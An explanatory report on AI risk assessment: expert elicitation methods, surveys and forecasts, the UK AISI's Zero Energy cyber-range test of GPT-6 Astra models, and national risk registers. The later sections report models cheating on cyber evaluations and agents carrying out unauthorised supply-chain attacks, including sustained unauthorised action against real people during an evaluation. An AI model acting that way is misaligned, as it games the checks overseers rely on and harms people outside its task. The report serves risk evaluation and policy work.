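The Safety Report and the UN report both warn that safeguards lag behind capabilities, that models can recognise when someone is testing them, and that policymakers face an evidence dilemma. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if two separate groups had reached these conclusions from separate evidence, so officials who treat the reports as two independent opinions may give it too much weight.

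The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report share people and evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The panel also cites that report as evidence, for example for its claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. California's working group had relied on the Safety Report's first edition for its account of the risks. On some questions, therefore, a minister who reads all three documents is relying on one source.

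Suppose a panel is three times as likely to report a finding if it is true as if it is false. If two independent panels both report it, their reports multiply the odds that it is true by nine. If the second panel only repeats the first, the two reports multiply the odds by three. For the two AI reports, the multiplier is between three and nine. Thirty-seven of the UN panel's 40 members have no named role as chair or senior adviser in the 2026 Safety Report, and they could have refused to adopt its conclusions. But they read much of the same research, so their agreement is better evidence that the report interpreted the research correctly than that the research is right.

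Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that develops what it considers safer kinds of AI. He founded Mila, a research institute in Quebec whose staff share the Safety Report's secretariat with the UK AI Security Institute. A finding that current training methods produce agents with unwanted goals supports LawZero's case for a different approach, though he may well have founded LawZero because he had already reached that conclusion. Both reports list his affiliation, either in print or on an official site. The overlap between his roles matters most for the Safety Report, because under the 2024 rules he decides whatever the advisers cannot settle. On the UN panel, he has no formal power to overrule his co-chair or the 38 other members.

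## How are expert opinions turned into probabilities, and how accurate are they?

Some researchers avoid the vague wording of panel reports by asking every expert for a number. They then merge the numbers into one estimate, which can nearly double depending on the formula they use.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In an early trial, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their final answers ranged from 167 to 360.

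In a Delphi study today, every expert gets the same briefing and answers alone, with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of the answers, including the arguments for the highest and lowest ones. The experts then revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stabilize or the planned rounds are complete. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. According to *Scalable Delphi*, a three-round study takes three to four months. Japan's government has run large Delphi surveys on future technology since 1971.

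Answers can converge because somebody supplied a useful fact, or because people dislike being the outlier. The final numbers look the same either way.

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi that does not aim for agreement. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the truth lies between the two limits.
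2. Discuss: the experts see one another's answers and talk them through with a facilitator, to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine these answers mathematically, usually with a plain average.

Australian researchers refined the protocol in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded from 2011 to 2015. Since then, most of the protocol's users have worked on conservation and biosecurity.

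The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed first testing the experts with questions whose answers the analyst knows and they do not. For each question, an expert gives a middle value and two limits, with a 5% chance that the true answer is below the lower limit and a 5% chance that it is above the upper one. An expert is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the lower limit, one above the upper limit, and nine between the middle value and each limit.

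Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored. An expert who matches the pattern exactly scores 1. The score is about 0.1 if six of the 20 true answers fall outside the expert's limits, three on each side, and about 0.0001 if ten do. The analyst multiplies this score by a second one, which rewards narrow ranges, and uses the product as the expert's weight. Experts below a cut-off usually get no weight.

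The World Health Organization has used Cooke's method to estimate how much disease comes from contaminated food. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance on questioning experts includes both Cooke's method and a version of Delphi. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the longest experience with structured elicitation in general. For its 1990 assessment of five nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

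Weighting experts by their scores on test questions only helps if skill on those questions carries over to the question being assessed. A volcanologist can take a test on past eruptions, but there is no list of past AI catastrophes to test an AI expert on. None of the AI studies described below weights its experts by such a test.

### Four answers, three averages

Suppose four experts put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 14%, and the median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 7.5%.

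Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The four answers become odds of 1/99, 1/19, 1/9 and 2/3. The fourth root of their product is about 0.079, which converts back to a probability of 0.079/1.079, or 7.3%.

| Rule | Original answers | If the highest answer were 80% | If the lowest answer were 0.01% |
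|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14% | 24% | 13.8% |
| Median | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 7.3% | 11% | 2.4% |

A government that would not accept a risk above 10% would act if it used the mean, but not if it used the median or the geometric mean of the odds. Each rule can be defended. The mean is right for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the correct probability. The median limits the effect of one extreme estimate. The geometric mean of the odds gives more weight to very small probabilities, so a single expert who is sure that nothing will happen can lower it a lot.

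Weighting could raise or lower the result. If the expert who said 40% did badly on the test questions and got a tenth of the weight, with the rest shared equally, the weighted mean would be 8.8%. If that expert did best and got 60% of the weight, it would be 26%. But in a 2019 study of ice sheets and sea level, which involved 22 specialists, Cooke's weights gave about the same median for 2050 as equal weights did.

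An organiser who picks the rule for combining the experts' answers after seeing them can in effect choose the result. A single average also hides how far apart these four experts are, with the highest estimate 40 times the lowest.

### The 272-expert study

A core team of five researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the largest recent Delphi study of AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. They recruited people through their own contact list, referrals, professional networks and an open self-nomination form. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The team invited 826 people directly or by referral, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. About a hundred more participants came through the open form and wider networks. Nearly half of those who named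 an employer worked at universities, and nine worked at leading AI companies.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all of them. They judged 24 risks, but each expert estimated severity only for risks within their expertise. The number of experts qualified to estimate a risk's severity ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

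For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a comparable intangible harm such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

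| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive pressure among developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean of at least 10%. With them, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

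In these figures, an event that causes $100 billion in losses counts as a catastrophe, even without mass death. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it during pilot testing because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The 18 risks also overlap. If each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if all 18 described the same disaster. The team did not ask for a combined probability and warns against inferring one.

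The percentages are means, and the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are. A worried minority could therefore raise the mean well above the typical answer, as in the four-expert example. The percentages also depend on who took part. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than their colleagues, and that experts may be most alarmed about their own speciality.

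A Delphi study should also report how the estimates changed between rounds. Between rounds, the team gave participants charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments, and filled in their previous ratings to save them time. The main text doesn't report how much the estimates then changed, but the data are public, so other researchers can calculate it. A small change would be hard to interpret, because leaving a pre-filled answer as it is takes the least effort.

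Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Two of the 188 authors work for the bank. Many of the authors were also participants. Their answers were anonymous and the core team did the analysis, so no single participant could easily have steered the result. But these authors were reviewing a summary of their own opinions, so the findings had fewer than 188 independent checks.

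The public summary goes a little further than the data. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says "experts point to three implications", one of which is that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement behind it. These implications are the researchers' own interpretation of the results. The experts did assign most responsibility to developers and governments, and some called for regulation in their comments, but the team did not ask them which measures would work, as the paper acknowledges.

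### What counts as a disaster

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much their estimates depended on the size of the disaster in the question.

The smaller disaster was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two expert figures gives a rough estimate of a 15% chance by 2031.

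The larger disaster was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put its probability by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A headline about "the chance of an AI disaster by about 2030" could therefore use 15%, 1% or 0.08% from the same survey.

By 2100, the chance of the larger disaster rises to 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. To get an overall figure, a reader must estimate how likely each scenario is. If these were the only two and rapid progress had a 30% chance, the overall risk by 2100 would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. Readers who disagree about the speed of AI progress can accept the experts' answers and still reach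 quite different totals.

Precise questions also have the drawback that they can exclude closely related events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided that this did not count because the models had already been released. That decision followed from the question's wording, though many people would say that the government had done roughly what the question was about.

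### Eleven people and one question

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes an IDEA workshop on a narrower subject. Participants assumed that an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035. They estimated the probability that a government-led project would have built and acquired it. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when to start and stop development and took possession of the finished model.

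The organisers invited 26 people, and 11 took part: six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy. In a three-hour online session they received training in forecasting, gave private estimates with reasons, read one another's answers, looked at historical data, held a discussion and estimated again. The mean of their final estimates was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy specialists 40%.

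Participants also estimated the probability of five ways such a project could happen: a government-led consortium of laboratories (14%), a single private contractor (9%), a government laboratory (4%), nationalisation (4%) and legal compulsion (3%). These add up to 34%, and seven of the 11 participants gave estimates that matched their total exactly. This check catches people who haven't thought their answer through, though a consistent answer can still be wrong.

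The historical data covered 35 American innovations. The government had led 78% of the very large projects but only 23% of past AI developments. A simple statistical tool that gave every category equal weight produced an estimate of 59%. Participants could see this figure, but their final estimates were far lower, presumably because they thought past AI developments were a better guide than very large projects such as dams or moon landings. Few participants changed their estimates much during the workshop, and the first estimates closely predicted the final ones.

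Participants also gave a range around their own probability, and on average that range ran from 11% to 61%. The organisers concluded that policymakers should prepare for both government-led and private development. That advice would be the same at 25% or 45%, so the estimate did not need to be precise for this purpose.

### Breaking an attack into steps

Estimating the risk of a whole catastrophe requires an expert to weigh dozens of things at once, so risk modellers divide the event into parts and ask about each one. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides a criminal attack on a large American company into six parts: the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that a deceptive email gets them in, the chance that they then create and install working malicious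 software, the chance that they then reach their goal, and the damage if they do. Multiplying the six gives the expected damage per year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 groups each make four attempts a year, the three chances are 20%, 25% and 40%, and a successful attack does $10 million in damage. The expected damage is 200 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 × $10 million, or $40 million a year. If AI raises the chance of making working malicious software from 25% to 35% and changes nothing else, the expected damage rises to $56 million a year.

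Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming that the attackers have completed the earlier ones. This avoids the error of treating the steps as independent. For example, an expert can give the second step a higher probability if they think attackers good enough to pass the first will probably pass the second.

Murray and colleagues asked their experts only about the malicious software. Professional forecasters in another project had estimated the baseline without AI at 25%. The experts saw five hacking exercises from Cybench, a set of tests for AI models. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve each one. For each exercise, the experts estimated the attackers' chance of success if that exercise were the hardest one a model could solve. They put the chance at 30–35% for the models of the time and at 40–65% for a model that could solve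 the hardest exercises.

Seven experts answered every question, but the team excluded two who had misunderstood the questions. The remaining five had worked in separate groups of three and two, with 15 minutes per exercise. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. The other thought that tidy exercises have little in common with messy real attacks. On the fourth exercise, the first group's three estimates moved from 55%, 40% and 60% to 60%, 55% and 60%. With only that group, the team would have reported a close consensus and missed the main disagreement, about what the test measures.

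*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by an overlapping team, extends the approach to nine kinds of attack. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to work on the ransomware model. Each had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI capability, which meant up to 50 sets of estimates per round. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out the procedure, explains that it uses experts because nobody knows how to calculate risk directly from a model's test scores, though that would be better.

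A computer combines the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value from each of that expert's ranges, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. Using one expert at a time avoids mixing optimists' answers with pessimists'. The result is a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

The nine experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Multiplying their estimates magnifies such differences. For example, raising each of four factors by 20% roughly doubles the total risk, while raising each by 50% increases it fivefold. The team therefore advises against using the model's exact numbers for decisions. It considers the model more useful for finding where experts disagree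 and for comparing different kinds of attack.

### Language models as stand-in experts

For the other eight attacks, the team replaced the human panel with five copies of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, each playing a different kind of security specialist. In the ransomware case, where both panels gave estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human panel's estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the model's.

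The model's answers implied that current AI made espionage by highly capable attackers less dangerous. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average. This second effect came from the method and is not evidence about espionage.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz tested whether such panels can be trusted. Nobody can observe the true probability that a criminal group succeeds, so they first used questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a set of hacking tests, showed a language model the other agents' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. The two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had average errors between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, while averaging the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to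 20 points. The models' advantage disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and tests, so the models were using what they knew about the agents, not just patterns in the scores.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated earlier human studies with AI models. On the malicious software question, GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the more worried human group on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6 points. Both models estimated that ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120.

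In the ransomware study, the models' estimates of the ransom were far too low. The question asked only about the size of a payment, but the models' written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the typical payment of $550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim pays. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1 then stayed within 6% of the human median. Reconvening a human panel to fix the ambiguous wording would have been slow and expensive.

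None of this proves that the models can estimate the risk of a real attack, because a criminal campaign depends on motives, money and luck, while a hidden test score resembles the scores around it. Agreement with human experts is also weak evidence, since the experts might be wrong. The models' own ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Simulated specialists also vary little when one model plays them all. Five characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and by 0.5 after they had seen a summary of each other's views. Different models playing the same character still differed by 4.4 points. An official who wants a second opinion would therefore gain more from asking a different model than from giving the same model a new character.

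### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI's abilities have been too low more often than too high in recent years. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began a contest to predict how well AI would do on standard tests. The forecasters expected that by mid-2022 the best model would solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, but it solved 50%.

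Reviewers disagree about which group did worse in the forecasting contest. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the professional forecasters guessed too low and the experts guessed even lower. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters missed by the widest margin, and that Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The two accounts may describe different years or different experts, so the contest is a poor basis for ranking the groups.

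A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, however, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%.

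Superforecasters have a good record compared with experts on political and economic events up to a year ahead, which is why the organisers of the IDEA workshop included six forecasters. One of superforecasters' main techniques is asking how often similar things have happened before. This works well when the world changes slowly, but badly when a technology improves faster than any precedent.

Predictions have also overestimated AI's effects outside the laboratory. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Five years later, hospitals were still short of radiologists. A model can pass a test long before anyone redesigns a job to use the model, so forecasters who underestimated test scores may not have underestimated harm.

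The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In their survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. Although the two questions sound almost the same, the first group gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second gave a 50% chance by 2116.

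### Why rare catastrophes cannot be scored

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants debated for months, with rewards for persuasive arguments, but the gap barely narrowed. The experts expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did, and since then they have been more accurate on that point. This is a reason to doubt low estimates of extinction risk that depend on slow progress, but it doesn't show that the experts are right about what the progress will lead to, which none of the 38 questions could test.

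In 2026 the superforecasters gave the smaller disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a higher probability than the experts did, so they are not simply less worried about AI.

Waiting for outcomes does not do much to show whose estimate was better either. A period without a catastrophe reveals little, as with the Gladstone team's poll about 2024, and it reveals even less when the event is rarer. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance in every five-year period and another gives it 0.1%. Five years without one would favour the second forecaster by only 1.009 to 1 (99.9% divided by 99%). It would take about 250 such periods, or more than 1,200 years, to favour the second by ten to one. A catastrophe would favour the first by ten to one, but by then the estimate would be of little use.

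Researchers can score experts' forecasts on related questions whose answers will be known sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of how each type of forecaster performs. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and the median expert in the 2026 survey expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's next annual figure will provide a first check. Repeated errors on these easier questions would be a reason to doubt an expert's answers to the harder ones, although someone who predicts cybercrime losses well may still be poor at predicting a pandemic that starts with an AI-designed virus.

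### The charge of false precision

Critics object that a figure such as 21.5% makes guesswork look like measurement. Defenders usually reply that words are no more certain than numbers and merely conceal disagreement. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the office that produced the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement none of them had noticed when they approved the phrase.

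The two groups in the malicious software study could easily have done the same, since both would probably have signed a statement that advanced models "could provide meaningful assistance" to criminals. Their numbers showed that one group expected a large effect and the other a small one, and their written reasons explained why.

The reply is a good defence of asking experts for numbers, but a weaker defence of publishing one average to a decimal place. In the 272-expert study, the confidence interval around the 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This range only reflects how much the average might change with a different selection of similar experts. It doesn't account for the possibility that such experts as a group are too worried or not worried enough, which no survey of the same kind of people can measure.

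## How do test results become a government risk rating?

Experts can estimate how dangerous a model is, but finding out what it can do requires testing. Governments use evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, runs these tests. Even a clear result does not determine a risk rating, so officials also have to use judgement.

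### Two models and a simulated company

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range, a simulated computer network that people or AI models can attack without harming anyone. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped review its security design. Unlike in an earlier range, the designers did not plant a weakness for the models to find, so nobody knew beforehand whether there was a way through.

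The models' only objective was to take administrative control of the company's research systems, and AISI gave them no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Progress had been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, a small and weakly defended network, though AISI recorded only three successes in ten attempts. The December result surprised AISI's own specialists, who had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

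Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about this one network. A model with a true success rate of 78% there would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in 20, so the true rate is probably higher. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so as evidence about companies in general they are closer to a sample of one.

A second evaluator, Irregular, found a less uniform improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest, called "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15%, 17% and none. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels, which reflect human judgement, are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model.

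### No defenders and a head start

AISI lists many differences between Zero Energy and a real company's network. Some made the models' task easier than a real attack would be, and others made it harder.

| Condition in the test | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| Automated protection, but no people or AI systems responding to an intrusion | Easier than attacking a company with a security team |
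| A starting position that gave access to internal systems, by mistake | Leaves out much of the work of getting in |
| The models' safeguards against hacking switched off | Easier than using the public versions |
| One of Windows' built-in protections switched off | Easier than attacking a network that has it |
| No human guidance and a limited budget | Harder than for a skilled attacker who uses the model as a tool |
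| No neglected old systems and no real users | Probably harder than attacking many companies |
| No cloud services | Unlike most companies, with an unclear effect |

The lack of defenders in the test matters most for conclusions about well-run companies. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a security team that reliably noticed and cut off intruders within five hours would have stopped all of its recorded runs. A team that needed two days would have been too late for at least half of both models' runs. This comparison is rough because nobody was there to respond to alarms, so the models lost little by setting them off. The test provides no evidence on whether a model that had to stay hidden would have taken longer, failed, or succeeded anyway.

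AISI had meant the models to start outside the protected network and work their way in, but a configuration mistake let them reach internal systems from the beginning, without any login details. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise" in a passage quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The 12 successes therefore show what the model can do once it is inside the network, not whether it can break in. If a company's outer defences stopped 95% of attempts (an invented figure), an attacker who always succeeded once inside would still succeed in only 5% of attempts overall.

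The test still has some value despite the error, because the models had to overcome the company's internal defences. Real intruders also regularly get into company networks, for example with a stolen password, and the test is closer to the situation of a company where this has already happened. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others inside, which should show how much of the models' success depended on starting inside.

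These limits are compatible with AISI's statement that the results show the models' minimum capabilities. More computing power, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' performance, so the result is a lower bound on what they can do in a network like this one, but not on their success against a defended company. Journalists can easily miss this distinction, and Mathur's article mistakenly describes Zero Energy itself as weakly defended.

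Scores can also be too high because a model cheated. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by exploiting a flaw in the test has still shown skill, but perhaps not the skill the testers wanted to measure. Specialists therefore have to read the record of what a model did before they can say what its score means.

### From one network to the country

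The NCSC relied on its own judgement to generalise from one simulated network to British companies. In a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

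Haigh based this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters, which is relevant knowledge that AISI's test could not supply. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. However, the NCSC may see an unrepresentative set of networks, since organisations often call for help after something has gone wrong. "Some share" could also mean 1% of companies or 40%, and a minister deciding how much to spend on defence would need at least a rough range.

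Haigh also had to estimate who would have access to such a model. The public versions of the Astra models have safeguards, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without them. He cited AISI's finding that open models lag four to six months behind the leading ones in hacking ability, and concluded that models comparable to Astra would probably be openly available during 2027. AISI had published an estimate of this lag earlier in the year, with the caution that it did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability. The 2027 date is reasonable for planning, but it depends on open models continuing to catch up as quickly as before.

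The test is least informative about harm because it ended once the models had obtained a particular administrator credential. An intruder with that level of control might copy research files, shut down production or do nothing, and the damage would depend on the victim's business and backups. To gauge the consequences, an assessor has to look at real incidents. Engadget, for example, reports that an AI-powered hack put some online services of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, out of action for days.

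OpenAI made a different kind of judgement when it rated its own models. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. While Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. AISI considers its own result to support the Critical rating for both models.

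Zero Energy fits the second condition fairly well, if a simulated network counts as a hardened target. It provides much less support for the first, which requires many real systems. A rating of Critical therefore describes a capability, not the probability of a critical event or the marginal risk. The expert-based models of cyberattacks discussed earlier are meant to estimate the missing quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do.

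### When there is no attacker

A loss of control can happen without a criminal, but only if an AI agent tends to take harmful actions that nobody asked for, it has access to systems where it can do harm, and its operators fail to notice or stop it in time. Testers can measure the agent's tendency to take such actions in simulations. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software or services that other people rely on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

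AISI learned about the other two conditions by accident. It disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October, AISI published an investigation into why the model Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. By then AISI had tightened the security of its tests, and it ran Zero Energy without internet access.

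The incident is better evidence than a simulation that such behaviour can reach the outside world. But it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because a hacking test gives agents unusual tools and encourages them to attack. To estimate the risk to the public, an assessor would need to know how many businesses give agents similar access, how well they monitor those agents, and how often the agents misbehave on tasks unrelated to hacking. No test described here measures all of this, so the assessor has to ask people who deploy agents and form a judgement.

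### How a risk register scores a danger

The UK government compares national risks in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) covers 89 risks, from wildfires to attacks on electricity networks. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. This scenario is deliberately worse than what they expect, so that hospitals, councils and companies can prepare for something serious without planning for every imaginable disaster.

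The department responsible for a risk then estimates the percentage chance that the scenario will happen at least once within two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism, or within five years for accidents and natural hazards. This percentage becomes a score from 1 to 5.

| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
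| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

Officials can use data and models to assess the risk of floods and accidents. For malicious risks, they assess the attackers' intent, the attackers' capability and the targets' vulnerability, then combine the three into one percentage. Zero Energy provides evidence mainly about capability, with some about vulnerability. It provides none about intent, for which the government relies on its intelligence agencies.

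Officials score impact separately, considering seven kinds of effect, including deaths and injuries, damage to the economy and the environment, public outrage, and disruption to essential services such as water and health care. The likelihood and impact scores determine where the risk sits on a grid. Hundreds of experts from inside and outside government contribute to the classified assessment or challenge it, which is a useful check when the department that scores a risk must also manage it.

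The scores make it easy to compare very different dangers at a glance, but they are too coarse to register many of AI's effects, so an unchanged score doesn't mean that AI has made no difference. If AI tripled the chance of a particular cyberattack within two years from 6% to 18%, the score would stay at 4, whereas a rise from 4% to 6% would move it from 3 to 4.

The two assessment periods create another problem. An attack with a 4% chance in two years scores 3. If the danger stays constant, the attack has about a 10% chance over five years, but a flood with that same five-year chance scores 4. The register puts both on the same grid so that they can be compared like for like, which can make attacks look rarer than they are relative to natural hazards. A shorter period does suit attacks, because attackers' methods change faster than natural hazards do.

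### AI in the registers of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 register has no entry for an AI disaster among its 89 risks. It covers acute risks, which are distinct events that require an emergency response, but the government classed AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, communities or national security. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks separately, with one chapter on the effects of AI's use and capabilities and another on the dominance of global technology companies.

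In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios for a loss of control over AI. In his written reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to including them. He said that the government kept all risks under review and noted that AI was listed as a chronic risk.

The chronic category suits slow changes such as growing dependence on AI in public services. It is a poor fit for an AI agent suddenly disabling a payment system, which would be a distinct event requiring an emergency response. The best argument for leaving such a scenario out of the register is that officials would have to write a reasonable worst case and estimate its likelihood as a percentage, and experts disagree too much about both. The register also focuses more on consequences than on causes. An emergency planner who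 has prepared for a national power failure can use much of that plan whether the cause is a storm, a foreign government or a malfunctioning AI system.

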